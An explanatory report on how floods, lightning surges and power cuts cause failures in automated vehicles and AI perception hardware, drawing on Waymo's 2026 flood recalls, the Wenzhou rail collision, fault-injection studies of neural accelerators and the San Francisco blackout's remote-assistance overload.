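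The current pushes the car sideways with a force of ½*ρCAv*², where *ρ* is the density of water, *C* a drag coefficient of about 1.1, *A* the submerged area of the car's side and *v* the speed of the current. For a body 4.5 metres long, the force is about 620 newtons at 1 metre per second, which doesn't move the car, and 2,480 newtons at 2 metres per second, which makes it slide. The car would float in still water 55 centimetres deep.

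*Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, Australia's national guideline for flood engineers, sets limits on water depth, current speed and the product of the two for three classes of stationary vehicle.

| Vehicle | Greatest depth, still water | Greatest depth at 3 m/s | Limit on depth × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, under 1,250 kg | 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m²/s |
| Large car, over 1,250 kg | 0.40 m | 0.15 m | 0.45 m²/s |
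| Large four-wheel drive, over 2,000 kg | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m²/s |

The classes also depend on length and ground clearance, so a heavy car with a low floor counts as a large car, not a four-wheel drive. Under the guideline, no depth is safe when the water flows faster than 3 metres per second.

Even these limits may be too high for small cars. Engineers at the University of New South Wales put real vehicles in a test tank and reported that a Toyota Yaris of about a tonne could move in 15 centimetres of water flowing at 1 metre per second. The guideline allows twice that depth at that speed. The US National Weather Service tells drivers that about 30 centimetres of rushing water can carry away most cars, and 60 centimetres can carry away SUVs and trucks.

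At speed, a car can lose its grip in shallower water, because its tyres can ride up on a film a few millimetres thick. Water may also get into the electronics, a separate hazard that manufacturers check for with ingress tests.

### Reading depth from the waterline

Many automated cars carry a detailed map that includes the height of the road surface. In principle, such a map lets software estimate the depth without seeing the bottom. The surface of a still pool is level, so its height everywhere equals the height of the road at the water's edge. The depth at any point is then

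*d* = *w* − *z*

where *w* is the mapped height of the road at the waterline and *z* its mapped height at the point in question.

Suppose a road slopes down at a steady 4% to a creek crossing. The camera finds the water's edge where the map gives a height of 12.40 metres, and the lowest point of the crossing is at 12.15 metres. The estimated depth at that point is 25 centimetres, 15 centimetres below the Australian limit for a large car in still water.

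That margin is less reliable when the car is farther from the water. For a camera 2 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 1.7 metres of road at a distance of 58 metres, so a one-pixel error in locating the waterline changes the estimated depth by about 7 centimetres on this slope. If errors in the map and the car's position independently contribute another 5 centimetres, the combined standard error is about 8 centimetres. With normally distributed errors, the chance that the water is actually deeper than 40 centimetres is about 4%.

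The same flood is much harder to judge in time on a fast road than on a slow one. At 25 mph (40 km/h) the car can stop in 27 metres, so it can wait for a closer view, in which one pixel covers only 36 centimetres of road. The chance that the water is too deep then falls to about 0.2%.

If the creek has washed away a metre of road beneath the surface, the water is 1.25 metres deep, but it still meets undamaged road at the same two edges. The software has the same waterline and map as before, so it still calculates a depth of 25 centimetres and a 4% risk. Better cameras would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. Only information about the road after the damage, from an inspection or from a vehicle that has just tried to cross, could correct it.

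The calculation also assumes still water. In a current the surface slopes, and a difference in height between the near and far waterlines can reveal the slope. The waterline does not show the water's speed, which the guideline limits to 1.8 metres per second for a large car in water 25 centimetres deep. Software might estimate the speed by tracking foam or branches across several images.

### San Antonio and the recall

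Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In April one of its cars became stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Later, on 20 April, heavy rain flooded another road and the water swept a second Waymo into Salado Creek. Both cars were empty and nobody was hurt.

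In the second incident, the car drove into floodwater that its sensors and software had already detected. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, that on a road with a 40 mph limit the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

The failure was still not purely a planning error. "Potentially untraversable" suggests that the system had not established whether the car could get through, and the report contains no mention of a depth estimate. With only that information, a planner can either treat all doubtful water as impassable, and stop for many harmless puddles, or slow down and carry on, which fails when the water is deep. Waymo described the defect as the second behaviour, in which its cars might slow but not stop on higher-speed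 roads. The field for the cause is blank in the report.

On 24 April, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all fitted to vehicles capable of driverless operation. Waymo estimated that every one of the systems had the defect. No car had to go to a workshop, and Waymo had no private owners to notify because it owns the whole fleet.

By the day of the creek incident, Waymo had already applied an interim remedy to all the affected vehicles. It restricted when and where the cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, the company said it was refining its operations during intense rain and "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur". The report mentions no change to what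 a car does once it has detected deep water.

The report says only that Waymo is developing a final remedy. NHTSA did not accept that as complete. Its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marks the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report. There was no public sign of a final remedy by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Waymo has filed one.

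Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones went further. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software updates that improve recognition of these zones and reduce speed near them. A filed remedy does not prove that a problem is solved, however. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents including three cars entering an active construction zone, and the company then issued two more recalls. Those recalls concern closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, not flooding (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

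### Atlanta and the wider pauses

On 20 May, with the interim limits in place, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during storms in Atlanta and got stuck. Footage showed a car stopped in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Stopping is normally the safe response to a hazard, but in rising water it leaves the car exposed.

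Waymo told the AJC, Atlanta's daily newspaper, that this was the only vehicle that needed recovery, though the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. It blamed the speed of the storm, saying the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company uses such alerts, along with other weather data, to decide when to restrict its cars.

If that account is right, it shows a weakness in the interim remedy. Limits based on weather and maps work only if Waymo can predict where and when water will collect. When the prediction fails, safety again depends on what the car does when it reaches the water, which is the behaviour the recall identified as defective. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

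One passenger's experience that day suggests more than one kind of failure. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute trip. Her Waymo first pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stalled for several minutes before getting itself out. Under a bridge, other cars were getting through in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck again.

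Unlike the San Antonio car, which slowed down, this car did not slow at the second flood, so it may not have detected the water at all. But a passenger cannot tell what the software detected, and Waymo has not published data from the trip. At the bridge, the traffic in the left lane was evidence of the water's depth that the car either missed or did not use.

By 21 May Waymo had halted its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. Service was still paused in a fifth city, San Antonio, where Texas Public Radio had expected it to restart. A few days later Semafor reported six cities. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in four other cities because of construction zones.

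Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that the pause was a responsible short-term step, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving with people supervising or at the wheel. That data will be slow to collect because floods are rare and dangerous to enter on purpose.

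### San Francisco, November 2026

On 18 November a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, to a depth of about three feet (90 centimetres) in one area. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it was blocking one of the few lanes that cars could still use. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026).

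Stopping may well have been safer for the Waymo than driving on, but it created a new danger for the people behind it. The shallowest lane of a flooded street is a poor place for a minimal risk condition. To choose a better place, the car would have had to determine which lanes were passable, which depended on how deep the water was in each.

Elsewhere in the city, a rider reported that his car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it met one flooded street after another. On Fell Street, three remote specialists took half an hour to move a stopped car into the right lane. Remote staff can help with a single confusing scene, but the camera images they receive don't show how deep muddy water is either.

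Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents. But the rider's account implies that cars were encountering floodwater from about 9 a.m.

The stop on Oak Street does not show that Waymo had corrected the April defect. That defect concerned higher-speed roads, and Oak Street is a city street, so the original software might have stopped there too.

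Five days later, the company paused its Bay Area service before the rain arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because severe storms and exceptionally high tides were forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause matched city officials' advice at the time to avoid nonessential travel. Suspending service is practical for a few days of exceptional weather, but not every time it rains.

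### Human drivers in floodwater

People cannot see through muddy water either, and many drive into it. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of flood-related drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into floodwater. About 15 minutes after the Waymo stopped on Oak Street during the November storm in San Francisco, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater.

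None of this shows whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people in floods. A fair comparison would require knowing how many flooded roads each group encountered, and how often each turned back, drove through safely or got stuck. Nobody has published those figures for Waymo. Its flood incidents also get far more press coverage than those involving family cars.

Human drivers and automated cars make different mistakes. A driver who knows the street may remember where it dips, watch the car in front, or ask someone on the pavement, but may also be late for work and overestimate what the car can get through. Being late doesn't affect an automated car's decisions, and the car can carry a map of every dip, but it may fail to use freely moving traffic in the next lane as evidence that the water is shallow. The draft UN regulation uses a competent human driver as its standard, which is stricter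 than average behaviour here because a competent driver who cannot judge the depth turns round.

A software mistake is also shared by the whole fleet. The defect behind the San Antonio incident was present in all 3,791 systems, whereas one person's bad judgement puts one car in the water. Restrictions can be applied just as widely, and faster than any authority can change the habits of several thousand human drivers. The interim limits reached all 3,791 systems on the day of the incident, and a single decision took the Bay Area fleet off the road in November.

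## Lightning and power surges: from electrical disturbance to wrong output

Storms that flood roads often bring lightning, which can disturb a perception system in two ways. Its light can overexpose a camera for a fraction of a second, after which the camera recovers by itself. Its current can also send a surge through cables into the electronics, which can leave a sensor or processor producing wrong data long after the storm has passed. Almost no public research tests AI perception against real lightning, so the evidence comes from electrical engineering, experiments on chips, and a railway accident that involved no AI.

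### The flash in the picture

A lightning flash usually consists of several strokes about 50 milliseconds apart, each at its brightest for roughly a tenth of a millisecond. A camera pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, or saturated, it gives the same maximum value however much more light arrives, so that part of the picture loses its detail.

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the picture one after another. If a camera takes 16 milliseconds to read 1,080 rows and exposes each row for 2 milliseconds, a lightning stroke of 0.1 milliseconds falls within the exposure of about 140 rows and leaves a bright band across 13% of the picture. A detector may miss a pedestrian in the band. At night, when exposures are longer, the band can fill the whole picture. The camera's automatic exposure control may then darken the next few frames,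 even though the stroke has ended.

A flash with several strokes can last half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can usually bridge such a gap, unless the pedestrian is already very close or has only just appeared. Lightning should affect lidar and radar much less. A lidar's receiver has a filter that blocks most light outside its own narrow band, and lightning emits very little at radar's 77 GHz. A flash is unlikely to damage the camera. Possenti and colleagues list pixels that intense light has destroyed, but their example is a lidar's laser, which the camera's lens can focus onto a tiny spot.

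### How a strike gets into a cable

A typical stroke peaks at about 30,000 amperes within a few microseconds. The current creates a magnetic field around the lightning channel, and a changing field induces a voltage in any loop of wire nearby. For a loop of area *A* at a distance *r*, the voltage is at most

*V* = (*μ*₀*A* / 2π*r*) × d*I*/d*t*

where *μ*₀ is the magnetic constant and d*I*/d*t* the rate at which the current changes. Take a roadside camera whose power and data cables run 20 centimetres apart for 50 metres and connect to the same equipment at both ends. They enclose 10 square metres. If the current rises by 30,000 amperes in 2 microseconds, a stroke 100 metres away induces up to 300 volts in that loop.

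The ground can deliver a much larger shock. As the current spreads through the soil, it briefly raises the ground's voltage, most of all near the strike. In uniform soil with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres, the voltage rises by about 9,500 volts 50 metres from the strike and 4,800 volts at 100 metres. If the camera's pole is 50 metres away and its control cabinet is 100 metres away, the cable between them connects two earths that differ by about 4,800 volts, which can destroy the camera even if the lightning doesn't hit the camera, its pole or its cable.

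### From the cable to the chip

A well-protected camera has several layers of surge protection. The power line may first pass a gas discharge tube, a small gas-filled capsule that conducts above a certain voltage and diverts the current to earth. The tube can carry thousands of amperes, but the voltage may reach several hundred volts before it responds. A coil or resistor slows whatever gets past the tube. A suppressor diode, which reacts within nanoseconds but can absorb much less energy, then limits the voltage to a few tens of volts.

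The voltage regulator behind the diode converts the supply, perhaps 12 volts, into the lower voltages that chips need. A processor core might run on 0.8 volts and tolerate a deviation of 5%, or 40 millivolts. The disturbance in this example has to shrink by a factor of about 120,000 between the soil and the processor. Engineers check the barriers with standard test pulses, but real surges vary in size and shape.

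Surge protection can itself interrupt the camera's power, because a gas tube short-circuits the line it protects while it is conducting. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor can keep a 10-watt camera running for about 4 milliseconds as the capacitor's voltage falls from 12 to 8 volts. If the interruption lasts longer, the camera restarts, even though the surge has damaged nothing.

A surge can bypass the regulator through the data lines. Many of these lines send each bit as a voltage difference between two wires, so a surge that raises both wires equally leaves the difference unchanged. Any imbalance between the wires turns part of the surge into a false signal. Heavy protection would slow down a fast data line, so designers often have to accept weaker protection there than on the power line. An optical fibre avoids the problem because glass does not conduct electricity, but the camera still needs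 power.

### Roadside cameras, cars, drones and aircraft

A roadside camera is so vulnerable because its cables are long. The table applies the induction formula to the same stroke 100 metres away, assuming plausible wiring loops and no shielding.

| Machine | Example of a wiring loop | Highest induced voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside camera | 50 m × 20 cm | 300 V |
| Aircraft | 20 m × 10 cm | 60 V |
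| Car | 4 m × 5 cm | 6 V |
| Drone | 30 cm × 2 cm | 0.2 V |

A car on the road has no cable to the ground, so it is not exposed to voltage differences between two grounding points. Its metal body also weakens the electromagnetic field inside. In a direct strike, most of the current flows over the outside of the body and jumps to the road near the wheels. Sensors in a plastic housing on the roof are outside the metal body, so it does not shield them. An electric car loses much of its electrical isolation while charging, because a cable connects it to the mains.

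A drone picks up little voltage from a distant lightning stroke, but it is small and light and often has a plastic frame, so it is unlikely to survive a direct hit. A hovering drone also cannot wait safely for its electronics to restart, because it falls about 20 metres if a two-second reset stops its motors.

Aircraft are the best prepared of the four. Lightning hits the average airliner about once a year, so regulators require the systems needed for safe flight to keep working during and after a strike. A metal skin carries most of the current along the outside, and manufacturers build metal mesh into composite skins for the same purpose. That experience doesn't transfer easily to roadside cameras or cheap drones, whose makers face no comparable requirement for their perception systems.

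### What a disturbed sensor delivers

A complete shutdown is the easiest outcome to handle because the data stop. If a camera takes ten seconds to restart after a reset, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 139 metres without its images. The camera's clock may also be wrong after the restart. If its timestamps are off by a tenth of a second, fusion software combines each image with lidar data recorded when the car, at that speed, was 1.4 metres farther back or forward.

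A disturbance on the data line can corrupt part of a frame, leaving stripes, noise or missing rows. A checksum, a short number calculated from the data and sent with them, exposes most errors that arise on the line, but not errors that occurred before it was calculated. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes faults of this sort in its lidar tests, modelling noise from malfunctioning internal circuits and electromagnetic interference at the receiver near airports and power plants. Possenti and colleagues list electrical overload among camera faults but note that public datasets cover weather much better than hardware faults.

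Surges can also cause hidden damage. Repeated surges wear out some protective components, and a surge can weaken a chip's insulation without breaking it. A camera damaged this way can pass its next inspection and fail weeks later, perhaps on a dry day, when nobody connects the failure with the storm.

A surge can also change values in memory or freeze the camera's picture while the rest of the system runs normally. These failures are the hardest to notice because data of the right size and format keep arriving on time.

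### Old data that looks new

Suppose a camera freezes just before a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the frames stop arriving, software that expects one every 33 milliseconds can detect the gap after three missing frames. By then the car has moved 1.4 metres and can still brake or rely on its other sensors. If the camera's buffer instead keeps delivering the last picture, the detector finds an empty road in every frame. Its confidence scores do not reveal the fault, because it is interpreting the old picture correctly. The car will not slow down for the pedestrian unless lidar or radar data trigger braking.

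Old data are still useful if the system has an accurate record of their age. Software can predict where a pedestrian will be a tenth of a second after the last picture, but not ten seconds after it, so designers set an age limit and discard older data. *FaultGene* (2026) tests such a rule on real driving hardware connected to a simulated world. Its test system delays the timestamps in the sensor data and treats a frame as missing if the delay is more than the perception model can tolerate.

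The rule works only if the timestamp records when the camera captured the picture. If the computer adds the timestamp when a frame leaves the buffer, a frozen picture gets a new time with every delivery and never counts as too old.

### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172, according to Han (2012), which reports on the official investigation. The accident is a well-documented case of a lightning strike that left a safety system with old data, although the signalling equipment used no AI.

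Railways commonly locate trains with track circuits, which pass a current through a section of rail. A train's wheels connect the two rails and change the current, so the equipment registers the section as occupied. A broken wire or a loss of power should also make the section register as occupied, so the worst result of a fault is an unnecessary red signal. Engineers call this design fail-safe.

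The equipment at Wenzhou South station did not fail safely. While the track was empty, lightning blew a fuse in the circuit that collected the track data. The data stopped updating, and investigators found that the equipment kept controlling the signals as if the track were still empty. Railway Gazette reports that a technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green.

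The dispatcher was handling at least ten trains in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. He allowed train D3115 to proceed with caution and told its driver to stay below 20 km/h if he met red lights. The disturbed signalling then stopped the train. The driver tried to override the automatic protection but could not reach the dispatcher by radio. The control centre display showed the track as clear, so the dispatcher let the next train, D301, proceed.

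D3115 stood there for more than seven minutes. When it moved into the next section, where the track circuit worked, it reappeared on the display. The dispatchers tried to warn D301's driver, but the trains collided less than a minute later.

Lu, Peng and colleagues note in *Timed Fault Tree Models of the China Yongwen Railway Accident* that Chinese rules require a change in equipment status to appear on the central display within one second. That limit could not expose the fault at Wenzhou, because the display looks the same when nothing on the track has changed as when data have stopped arriving. A limit on the age of each reading would have exposed the fault.

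Lightning alone does not explain the collision. According to Han, the investigators found that the developer had not set up a formal team for the equipment or assessed it thoroughly, and that the railway ministry let it go into service before testing was complete. In the MIT thesis *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, Dong concludes that nobody had analysed the hazards systematically and recommends a fail-safe redesign. Railway Gazette reports that the government held 54 people responsible.

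*GeoShield* (2025) replays a version of the accident in simulation, with regular "heartbeat" messages that confirm a component is working. Ten seconds in, lightning cuts off the front train's communications, and the train brakes. The control centre does not receive the expected heartbeat and enters a safe mode 0.2 seconds later, which prevents the following train from going past the front train's last known position. Without the heartbeat check, a manual warning reaches the following driver 110 seconds after the strike, too late to prevent the collision.

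The result supports treating a missing heartbeat as a sign of danger, but the simulation does not include the kind of frozen data seen at Wenzhou. The control equipment there was still running, so it could have sent heartbeats on time while using an old reading of the track. Confirming that the information is current requires a timestamp on the measurement itself, because a heartbeat shows only that the sender is working.

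### One flipped bit

A disturbance can also change a single bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Many programs store numbers in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value of an ordinary number is

(−1)^*s* × 1.*f* × 2^(*e* − 127)

where *s* is the sign bit, *f* the fraction in binary and *e* the stored exponent. For 0.5, the sign and fraction bits are all 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The value is therefore 1 × 2^(126 − 127). Changing the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

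Most other bit flips change the same number far less. Flipping the sign bit of 0.5 gives −0.5, flipping the highest fraction bit gives 0.75, and flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.50000006. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit gives almost zero.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds the results. A weight of 10^38 overwhelms every other term in its sum, and the error can spread through all the later layers. The error can also disappear, because many networks replace negative sums with zero, however large they are.

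The effect of a flip also depends on the original number. In a weight between −1 and 1, the top exponent bit is 0, and changing it multiplies the weight by 2^128. If the weight is 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and changing it makes the weight almost zero. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to test networks with fewer trials. ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, has about 25 million weights, so in 32-bit form it has about 800 million possible single-bit flips. TreeFI groups values that respond similarly to flips and tests samples from each group. On two small networks, it needed up to 72 times fewer trials than an earlier sampling method.

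Many devices store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits how much a changed bit can alter a weight. If 64 represents a weight of 0.5, changing the sign bit gives −64, or −0.5. This error is large for that weight, but it cannot reach 10^38.

### Pulses on a real accelerator

Simulated flips don't cover every fault, because a disturbance can also corrupt a chip's instructions. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a real USB device that runs neural networks. They removed its case, held a 1-millimetre coil just above the chip and fired single magnetic pulses lasting 160 billionths of a second.

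Three image-recognition networks each received 256 pulses while running and 256 just before starting. After each pulse, the network classified 512 photographs. Without pulses, the networks classified 71 to 78% of the photographs correctly. The table shows the number of trials with each outcome. "Small error" means accuracy changed by between 1 and 50 percentage points.

| Network and time of pulse | No change | Small error | Collapse until reload | Hang |
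|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, working | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, working | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, working | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, before start | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, before start | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, before start | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

In a quarter of the trials, accuracy fell to 5% or less and stayed there until the experimenters reloaded the network. The chip reported no error and kept returning answers. Reloading restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulses had changed the contents of the chip's memory without damaging the chip.

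The collapsed networks failed in two ways. Some gave outputs at the highest value the chip could represent and put every photograph in the same class. Others gave outputs of normal size but used only about 350 different classes, while the healthy network used about 640. A check for abnormally large outputs would catch only the first kind of failure.

Kučerák and colleagues used some 16,000 earlier trials to search for sensitive spots, then tested one where errors were frequent and hangs relatively rare, so these rates are not the odds that lightning will disable a network. They suggest that the choice of network could improve reliability, but the data are only a weak guide to that choice. VGG-11 hung most often when the pulse came while it was working and least often when the pulse came before, and they have no confirmed explanation for this.

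The coil is also a poor model of how lightning reaches a chip. By the induction formula, a stroke 100 metres away induces only about 30 millionths of a volt in a loop of one square millimetre, roughly the scale of the coil. A distant stroke would therefore have to disturb the chip through its power or data connections. Kučerák and colleagues treat their pulses as a laboratory substitute for many brief disturbances, including supply glitches, and cite work showing that different methods cause overlapping but distinct patterns of failure. The experiment is good evidence that a brief disturbance can leave a chip giving wrong answers without any error message, but it is unknown how often a surge from lightning does this.

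### Which protections help

Surge protection and fibre links reduce the chance that a disturbance reaches the chip. If one does, the remedy depends on the kind of error it causes.

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a device when it stops responding. Kučerák and colleagues set theirs to five seconds, which suits a laboratory, but a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. A watchdog will not restart a collapsed network, because the network still produces output on time.

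Checking the weights when the network loads is not enough either, because pulses on an idle chip caused collapses about as often as pulses on a working one. Kučerák and colleagues propose periodically running a reference image with a known answer. A network that gets at most 5% of images right will probably fail this check, and the system can then reload it. Small errors are much harder to catch this way, since in some trials the pulse changed the answer for only one or two of 512 photographs, which a handful of reference images would almost certainly miss.

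Error-correcting codes add redundant bits to stored data that let the hardware detect whether a value has changed and sometimes restore it. *SANAI* (2026) embeds such a code in a network's 8-bit weights to protect them against deliberate attacks, but accidental bit flips have the same effect on a weight. In tests on 10,000 random blocks of weights for each number of flips, one version corrected every block with one or two flips.

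Another version of *SANAI* detects errors but does not correct them. It detected every flip in the second-highest bit and half of those in the bit below. It missed most flips in the lowest bits, which hardly affect accuracy. It also missed most flips in the sign bit, which change an 8-bit weight the most, and an alternative setting raised detection there only to about 21%.

These codes suit isolated bit flips better than power surges. *TreeFI*, like most such studies, also assumes that only one bit flips at a time, but a disturbed power supply can affect many bits at once. A code for the weights doesn't protect the chip's instructions and settings.

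Kučerák and colleagues also suggest running the network more than once and comparing the outputs. This reveals an error that affects a single calculation, but a network with corrupted weights produces the same wrong output each time. Comparing outputs from two separate chips avoids that problem, as long as one surge cannot reach both through a shared power supply.

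## Power cuts and failures that arrive together

A common-cause failure happens when one event makes several components or safeguards fail, such as a surge that reaches two chips through their shared power supply. The event does not have to damage anything. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis sent so many requests for human help at once that staff could not keep up. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for a response.

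### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, one that uses camera images and another that uses lidar. Over a year of driving, each misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 2% of the pedestrians appear during storms, when each detector misses 40% of them. In other weather each misses about 0.2%, so the yearly average is still 1%. During a storm, both detectors miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pedestrians. The chance that a pedestrian appears during a storm and both detectors miss them is therefore 0.02 × 0.16 = 0.0032, or about one in 310, which is 32 times the first estimate.

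The rule that holds in both cases is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

where P(*B* | *A*) is the probability that the lidar misses a pedestrian whom the camera has missed. In the example, 80% of the camera's misses happen in storms, when the lidar misses 40% of pedestrians, so this probability is about 32%. Multiplying 1% by 1% assumes that it is still 1%.

A third detector with the same weakness would help little. If the misses were independent, all three detectors would miss the same pedestrian once in a million, but because storms affect them all, they would do so about once in 780. Pairing the camera with a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in any weather would work much better, because multiplying the two miss rates would then correctly give the rate at which both miss.

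Reliability engineers often use a simplification called the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures affects both safeguards. If that share is 10% and each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about one in 925. The share is hard to choose because testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal it. Estimating it requires records of how often both fail in the same storm.

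### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco lost power, nearly a third of the city's Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers. PG&E blamed a substation fire and said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). KQED reported that some power cuts had started as early as 9 a.m., so the fire may not explain all of them. A storm that brings down power lines would also leave cars facing dark traffic signals.

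Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

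In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems in the first hours of the power cut. At about 3 p.m. it called some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

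City records show that the problems began earlier. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, firefighters who went to the substation at about 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Soon after 5:14 p.m., another stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a crew on its way to a building fire.

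Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for police, fire and ambulance crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. In the other cases, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. The agency's summary incorrectly reports the number of stops as the number of stalled cars.

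Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Dividing the total by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed may be counted in both figures.

The city received most of its reports about stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause in new rides, which could not free cars already waiting for an answer.

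### How a rare request becomes an overload

When a US senator asked seven automated-driving companies how often their vehicles need remote help, all seven refused to say, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The following example therefore uses invented numbers.

A hypothetical fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote workers. Each answer takes one minute, so the workers can handle 1,200 requests an hour. Each car sends a request about something other than traffic lights once every two hours, or 400 an hour across the fleet. It also requests confirmation at one in four dark signals. On an ordinary day, a car meets a dark signal once every 100 hours, so the fleet sends two of these requests an hour.

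During a blackout, each car would reach 12 dark signals an hour. The fleet would make 2,400 confirmation requests an hour, twice what the workers can handle, even though every car would be following the same rule as before.

The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars make no new requests. This happens when requests arrive as fast as the workers answer them, which is 1,200 an hour. Each moving car makes 3.5 requests an hour, so the queue settles with 1,200 / 3.5 = 343 cars moving and 457 standing still. The workers are dealing with 20 of the stopped cars, and the other 437 wait an average of 437/1,200 of an hour, or 22 minutes. About 200 cars are already at a standstill after ten minutes.

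| Invented case | Answers possible per hour | Cars standing still | Average wait for a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,200 | 7 | Almost none |
| Blackout | 1,200 | 457 | 22 minutes |
| Blackout, two minutes per answer | 600 | 629 | 61 minutes |
| Blackout, 40 workers | 2,400 | 114 | 2 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask at one in 20 dark signals | 1,200 | 15 | Almost none |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026. At that ratio, 800 cars would have roughly twenty workers, though the company could presumably assign more to a city in trouble.

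A blackout may also slow the answer to each request, since a jammed intersection is harder to judge. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. Freeing one car may require moving another first, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately. He also suspected that companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. A first-come, first-served queue gives a car in front of an ambulance no priority over one at the kerb.

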